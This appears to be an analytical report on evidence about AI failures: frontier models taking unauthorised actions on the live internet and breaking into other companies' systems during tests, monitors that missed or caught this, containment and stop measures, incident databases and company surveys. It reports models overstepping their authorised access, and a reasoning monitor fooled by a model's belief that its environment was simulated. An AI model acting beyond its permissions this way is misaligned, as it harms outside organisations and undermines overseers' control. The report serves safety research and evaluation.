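AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a misconfigured connection does not explain every case. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber testing, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Axios also mentions that Meta had reported a model escaping its test environment, and CNN reported in August that the model had hacked another company. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies.

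At least four developers were affected within a few months, so this is clearly not one company's mistake. It is still impossible to say how common such incidents are. Six of the runs behind Anthropic's first three incidents were among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500, but a useful failure rate would be based only on runs in which a model had both an order to attack and an open connection, and there may be far fewer of those. A company that has disclosed no incidents doesn't necessarily have a better record, since Anthropic had none to disclose until it looked for them.

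### Tests built from observed failures

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not show that Mythos 5 would behave this way. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

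The failure occurred 80% of the time in the situation that triggered it, so three runs of that situation would have exposed the problem more than 99% of the time. But nobody had thought to test it, and running the old tests ten times as often would not have helped.

The 30% rate for the newer models is harder to interpret because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the lower rate probably reflects a real improvement, since the newer models also did better on a separate test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had held out of training. The separate test matters because a developer that repeatedly trains and tests on a copy of one incident may fix only that incident.

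Developers can use observed failures to check monitors as well as models. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If a model deceives itself, a monitor that relies on its explanation can make the same mistake. Monitors therefore also need to check what a model has done, such as whether it has contacted an outside system.

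### When limited use is safer than wide release

A wide release would have exposed many of these failures too, possibly sooner, because more people would have been using the models. Limited use is better only if it prevents more harm than it causes by slowing discovery. With a chatbot, the harm prevented usually depends on the number of users, since a thousandth of the users will see roughly a thousandth of the bad answers.

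Limiting the number of users gives less protection when the model is an agent, because a single run can affect many systems. One run of Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems. As an invented example, suppose 500 employees use a model without safeguards, 500,000 customers would use it with them, and each person gives it the same number of tasks. The employees give it a thousandth as many tasks, but if it fails 20 times as often without safeguards, and each failure does 50 times as much damage, the expected harm is the same. The example shows why even a small group should normally use a model with its safeguards on. Testers who need to switch them off should do so only in a properly closed environment.

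Monitoring has to be fast enough to interrupt a failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates the safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes some of them. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Anthropic's runs, by comparison, lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. But the 35 seconds start only when the instruction is given, and in the Opus 4.6 case nobody knew about the problem until seven months later.

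The developer also has to be willing to stop, as OpenAI has done more than once. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. Some of those events may have happened before the August changes, so the second pause does not prove that the changes failed. Jackson criticises the company for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Stopping the model is only part of the response, because an outside organisation cannot protect itself from a test it doesn't know about.

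Stopping a run cannot restore deleted records or make people forget what they have read, so the test environment has to keep the model contained. Some precautions are simple. Software can check before every run that the environment cannot reach an outside address, and testers can give the model a permitted way to end a task it cannot complete. Anthropic now also requires testing partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

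But better isolation makes the tests less realistic. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but many customers want agents because they can use the web. A copy of a website cannot show everything a model would do on the real one, especially if the model recognises the copy. A developer could restore some realism by adding a few real websites whose owners have agreed to take part, a choice Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police were not given. The developer would keep the safeguards on and use a monitor that could block any action.

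## Incident databases and developer surveys

Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, which outsiders cannot do. Researchers who study AI failures across many companies mostly use databases of publicly reported incidents, or surveys that ask companies what went wrong. Developers can learn from these sources about kinds of failure they have not thought of, but cannot get a failure rate from them.

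### How the databases collect and merge reports

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. Members of the public and experts submit reports, and human editors decide what to include. Entry numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Because "alleged" harm is enough, an entry may describe a lawsuit that the company later wins. Dangers that have not yet led to harm or a near miss are recorded separately as "issues".

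The editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. For example, Dutch officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when that incident began or ended, and whether each family's case should count separately. The editors have proposed recording repeats of a known failure as "variants" of the existing incident instead of as new incidents. Entries therefore vary widely in size. One covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

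The OECD relies on software instead of editors. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the system worked as of September 2025. A commercial service gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. The software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already on the list, and a language model decides whether to merge it with any of them. Articles that appear more than four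 days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

The total is a poor count of failures because it includes hazards. Eight of the first 16 entries on the list in mid-September were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could make the price of Bitcoin crash. The merging is also unreliable. Two entries from consecutive days describe Anthropic stopping hostile groups, including one in Yemen, from misusing Claude, and probably come from the same announcement. Another entry combines the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The OECD does not verify the news reports and warns that they may contain errors.

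MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a third independent count. The tracker labels about half of the incidents as intentional, and the most common type of system in it makes deepfake videos. MIT says the model agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tool stores a short justification for each decision so that people can investigate mistakes, and it still misclassifies some incidents.

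The tracker classifies only 2% of incidents as occurring before deployment. Few of the faults found before release become public, so this figure does not show that testing is safe or that it catches nearly all faults.

### What 148 entries contain

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, which Atherton sorted into ten themes. The table groups these themes by how the harm came about, to help judge what testing could have done about them. A theme is deliberate misuse if someone typically used AI to deceive or hurt people and the AI did what that person wanted. It is malfunction if the system typically did something its users did not want. It is institutional use if an organisation used AI to make or guide decisions about people and the complaint is mainly about those decisions.

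| How the harm came about | Themes and number of entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), sexual imagery (12), other fake media and privacy harms (12) | 76 (51%) |
| Malfunction | Errors in legal and other formal records (19), physical systems such as robotaxis (18), chatbot conversations linked to violence or self-harm (11) | 48 (32%) |
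| Institutional use | Public power, civil rights and automated decisions (8), employment and pricing (5) | 13 (9%) |
| Mixed | Agents and cybersecurity (11) | 11 (7%) |

The totals are approximate because the rule applies to whole themes rather than to individual entries. At least four of the chatbot entries are closer to misuse, since they concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about an attack or about hiding bodies. Two of the political entries are malfunctions in which chatbots reportedly misjudged real wartime images.

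Pre-release testing can help most with malfunctions, but finding a fault does not always prevent the harm. Most of the 19 errors in formal records involve invented citations, false quotations or similar mistakes in court filings, reports and articles. Developers have known for years that chatbots make up sources, and OpenAI has measured how often its models fabricate facts, so more tests would only have confirmed the problem. Lawyers needed either a more reliable product or to look up each case before citing it. Testing is more useful for a product with a narrow purpose, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel, a legal research tool that reportedly produced false quotations in one of these cases. Its developer could give it 1,000 legal questions and check every quotation against the original.

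Testing helps against deliberate misuse if the request itself looks harmful. In one entry, users of X asked Grok to "unredact" photos of children and women from the Epstein files, and it reportedly produced images. A tester could have made a similar request before release and seen whether Grok refused. A voice-cloning program is harder to test this way, because cloning a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call takes the same steps as cloning the voice of an actor who has agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem with phishing emails. Banks and phone companies may be better placed than the developer to stop such scams.

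When institutions use AI systems, testing needs to cover the whole procedure, including how people act on the software's output. Two of the eight entries about public power concern the arrests of Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon, where the way police treated a match mattered at least as much as the software's accuracy. In some cases, better software could make the harm worse. One entry concerns a pricing program that allegedly let Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices, and if the allegation is true, a more effective program would have cost drivers more.

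Incidents in the mixed group fit more than one category. In one, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. This was misuse, but it was possible only because the bot had a weakness that red teaming might have found. Overall, pre-release testing seems directly relevant to roughly a third of the entries in the batch and to some of the rest. This share of entries doesn't measure the share of harm from AI.

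### Why the number of entries is not a failure rate

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes an entry

The database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 37%. If people used AI about 2.7 times as much, the failure rate could have halved and entries would still have risen by that amount. The increase could also have come entirely from editors having more time to search.

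The Kosovo entries show how much the editors' searches affect the counts. Fourteen of the 25 entries on political influence concern this country of fewer than two million people, partly because Atherton searched local coverage there after reports of manipulated media around an election. Without those 14 entries, political influence would drop from the second-largest theme to a tie for sixth. The search was still worthwhile because it preserved incidents that might otherwise have been lost to researchers abroad. Similar searches in other countries might turn up many more, which suggests that the record there is incomplete too.

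Reporting delays distort any trend. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, only 41 have an incident date between May and July 2026. The entry for Kimberlee Williams appeared about five years after her arrest, and several incidents involving AI agents in late July came too late to be included in the batch. A chart by incident date will therefore make the latest months look safer than they were until editors add the missing incidents, and a chart by entry date mostly shows when the editors did their work.

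Exposure, or how much people use a system, is usually unknown as well. Even if it were known, comparing entries per user would be unfair if journalists reported every mistake by a famous chatbot but ignored most of its rival's.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, show that knowing the exposure isn't always enough to compare systems fairly. California used to make companies that tested driverless cars report their mileage and each disengagement, meaning each time a car stopped driving itself during a test. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate, but a company that tests on difficult streets may have a higher rate than one that tests on easy streets, even if its cars are better. The state's motor vehicle department did not intend the reports for comparing companies. Lin and colleagues also point out that the organisation with the best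 data on failures often has a commercial interest in the result. They propose that anyone who compares systems should first specify the outcome, the exposure, the operating conditions and how the data were produced.

Near misses are another gap. The AI Incident Database accepts them, and one of its earliest entries concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But somebody has to notice a near miss and report it, and a chatbot's dangerous advice leaves no public record if the user ignores it. The database may therefore contain the least information about the failures that developers could learn from without anyone being harmed.

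A percentage can mislead too. The OECD notes that AI incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more attention. If reported incidents double while other AI news triples, the incidents' share falls. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on the monitor, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including privacy, child safety and cyberattacks, and presents its results more cautiously, as changes in media coverage.

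### Whether silence shows a lack of monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study whether organisations monitor their systems after release. They started with 1,365 records and removed scams, impersonation, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They used software to search the reports for evidence that organisations had met nine obligations or recommendations from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. For each provision that applied, the software labelled an incident compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

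In 77.1% of the 480 incidents (about 370), the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. Of those 24 incidents, 87.5% involved at least partial compliance with the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others.

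That contrast is partly circular. The software used monitoring-related keywords and how the incident was discovered to decide whether an organisation had monitored its system, so an incident detected by internal monitoring was likely to count as monitored by definition. A statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not address this circularity. The gap was much smaller for the NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%, which covers responses such as corrections and withdrawals as well as monitoring. This is probably a better guide to any real difference, though it still rests on 24 incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways.

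The label "non-compliant" also doesn't mean anyone broke the law, as the study makes clear. Many of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed. Nobody has yet compared the automated labels with legal experts' judgement, and the study leaves that comparison for future work.

The larger difficulty is that public reports often don't mention monitoring. For example, a recall report contained evidence that Waymo had been monitoring its cars. Someone who read only a news story about the federal investigation into Waymo and school buses could easily conclude that it had not.

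If an incident report doesn't mention monitoring, that may be only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose half of the organisations were monitoring their systems, but reports mentioned it in only one in five of those cases. Then 90% of incident reports would not mention monitoring, yet 44% of the organisations behind those incidents would have been doing it. The study's figure is almost the same, with at least partial compliance found for 9.4% of incidents and not for the other 90.6%. That 90.6% includes incidents for which the software had found too little evidence to decide, yet a later table describes continuous monitoring as "absent" in all of them.

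Another explanation for the high share of external detection is that monitoring works. Imagine 100 faults in systems that companies monitor and 100 in systems they don't. If monitoring catches 90 of the first 100 before anyone outside notices, and the other 110 faults all become public, then 91% of the public incidents will come from unmonitored systems. The public record would look almost the same if very few companies monitored anything. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this bias, but they still treat the high share as evidence that organisations fail to monitor.

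A fact's absence from a report is stronger evidence when such reports normally include it. American car recall reports usually describe how the manufacturer learned of the defect, so one that doesn't mention internal monitoring is fairly good evidence that monitoring did not find the defect. The same omission from a newspaper story is much weaker evidence. Omissions are weaker evidence still for data protection impact assessments, which organisations rarely publish. The study found no trace of an assessment in 99.6% of incidents, but that is almost no evidence of how many organisations carried one out.

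The study's positive findings are more dependable. It found that 57.5% of incidents involved a recall, suspension or other withdrawal, often after outside pressure. Withdrawing a product tends to make the news, so reports are less likely to omit it. The software may have miscounted some cases, since a report can use the word "suspended" about an employee. Still, the figure suggests that many organisations can stop a system once others notice the harm.

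### Why companies keep incident data private

Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they have the logs, the usage data and the engineers who know what went wrong. McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits is a major reason they don't. A plaintiff has to prove harm to win damages, and the plaintiff's lawyers would ask a court to make the company hand over any honest internal account of a failure and its cause. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies have good reason to expect similar cases about AI.

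This is a problem for the view that liability can replace some pre-release testing, because the threat of damages also gives a company a reason not to write down what it learns from failures. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, all of which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These records can help engineers without describing anything as a harm.

He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. For example, if a chatbot told a diabetic user to skip insulin, a lawyer could review the case and pass on a rule that the chatbot must never advise changing a prescribed dose without a doctor. Engineers could then write tests for the rule without circulating a memo about the injured user. This should make the company's product safer, but it would do little for competitors and might make it harder for the injured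 user to prove what the company knew.

McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents. Security specialists already share information about software flaws through a common public list, and companies generally accept that sharing benefits everyone. The plan is politically realistic, but it would leave out most of the harms in the database, at least at first. Agents and cybersecurity account for only 11 of the 148 entries from May to July.

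McGregor sees aviation as a model for AI incident reporting. Airlines and regulators have made flying very safe by studying past accidents and near misses, and he attributes people's willingness to report to a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator normally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

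Protecting pilots who report incidents works partly because pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the regulator controls. AI companies worry more about private lawsuits, which a friendlier regulator could not prevent. A law could limit the use of incident reports in court, but protecting every report would weaken the liability that gives companies a reason to be careful. A reasonable compromise would be to protect reports of near misses, which have no victims to compensate, while leaving records of actual injuries available to courts. Aviation analysts can also calculate incident rates because they know roughly how many flights take place. An AI reporting system would need companies to disclose how much people use their products as well as what went wrong.

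### Surveys of companies that test before release

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking companies about failures without requiring them to publish incident details. The technology news site VentureBeat ran several in 2026 on how businesses test AI agents and features built on language models. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that 42% of the October respondents who tested AI before release said their tests had missed failures. About half of those failures reached customers.

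In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen at least one feature pass those tests and then cause a customer-facing failure in the previous 12 months (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In an earlier survey, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), the share was 50%, and a quarter had seen it happen more than once.

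| Survey | Respondents | Reported a failure after passing tests | Did it reach customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in July 2026 | 157 | 50% | Yes |
| August 2026 | 140 | 61% of those that test | Yes |
| October 2026 | Not published with the result | 42% of those that test | In about half of cases |

The survey results are hard to reconcile. If about half of October's 42% had a failure that reached customers, that is roughly 21%, compared with 61% in August. If October's survey also asked about the past year, the two periods would mostly overlap, so a real change is unlikely to explain the drop. Differences in wording or in who answered are more likely explanations. Kota gives the usual range across the surveys as 42% to 52%, which excludes the August result.

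Each survey had a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. People who have just dealt with an embarrassing failure may be more interested in a survey on the subject. The groups also seem to have differed from each other, since the share of respondents who used OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, a surprisingly large change for one month. Even a perfectly random survey of 140 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the 61% figure applies only to respondents whose companies test.

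The question also measures how many companies had at least one failure, which depends heavily on how often they make releases. If each release that passes its tests has a 5% chance of failing later, a company that makes ten releases a year has a 40% chance of at least one such failure, and a company that makes 20 has a 64% chance. October's 42% would correspond to a failure in about one release in 19 if companies made ten a year, but only one in about 90 if they made 50. The first rate might be worrying and the second quite good, depending on what went wrong, since a "customer-facing failure" could be anything from a wrong delivery date to the loss of a customer's savings.

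Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. In the October survey, the 24% of respondents that let AI agents change live systems without human review reported far more failures that their tests had missed than the others did. Human review may well prevent failures, but companies that skip it probably also release changes more often. Companies with good monitoring may report more failures because they notice more of them. In the survey published in July, only about a quarter of companies ran real-time quality checks on live use, so many of the others may have had failures they never discovered.

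The surveys show that many companies had failures after their systems passed internal tests, and that few completely trust those tests. In the survey published in July, only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that results matched real-world outcomes poorly. Judging how well testing works would also require data on how many releases each company made and how many faults its tests caught before release.
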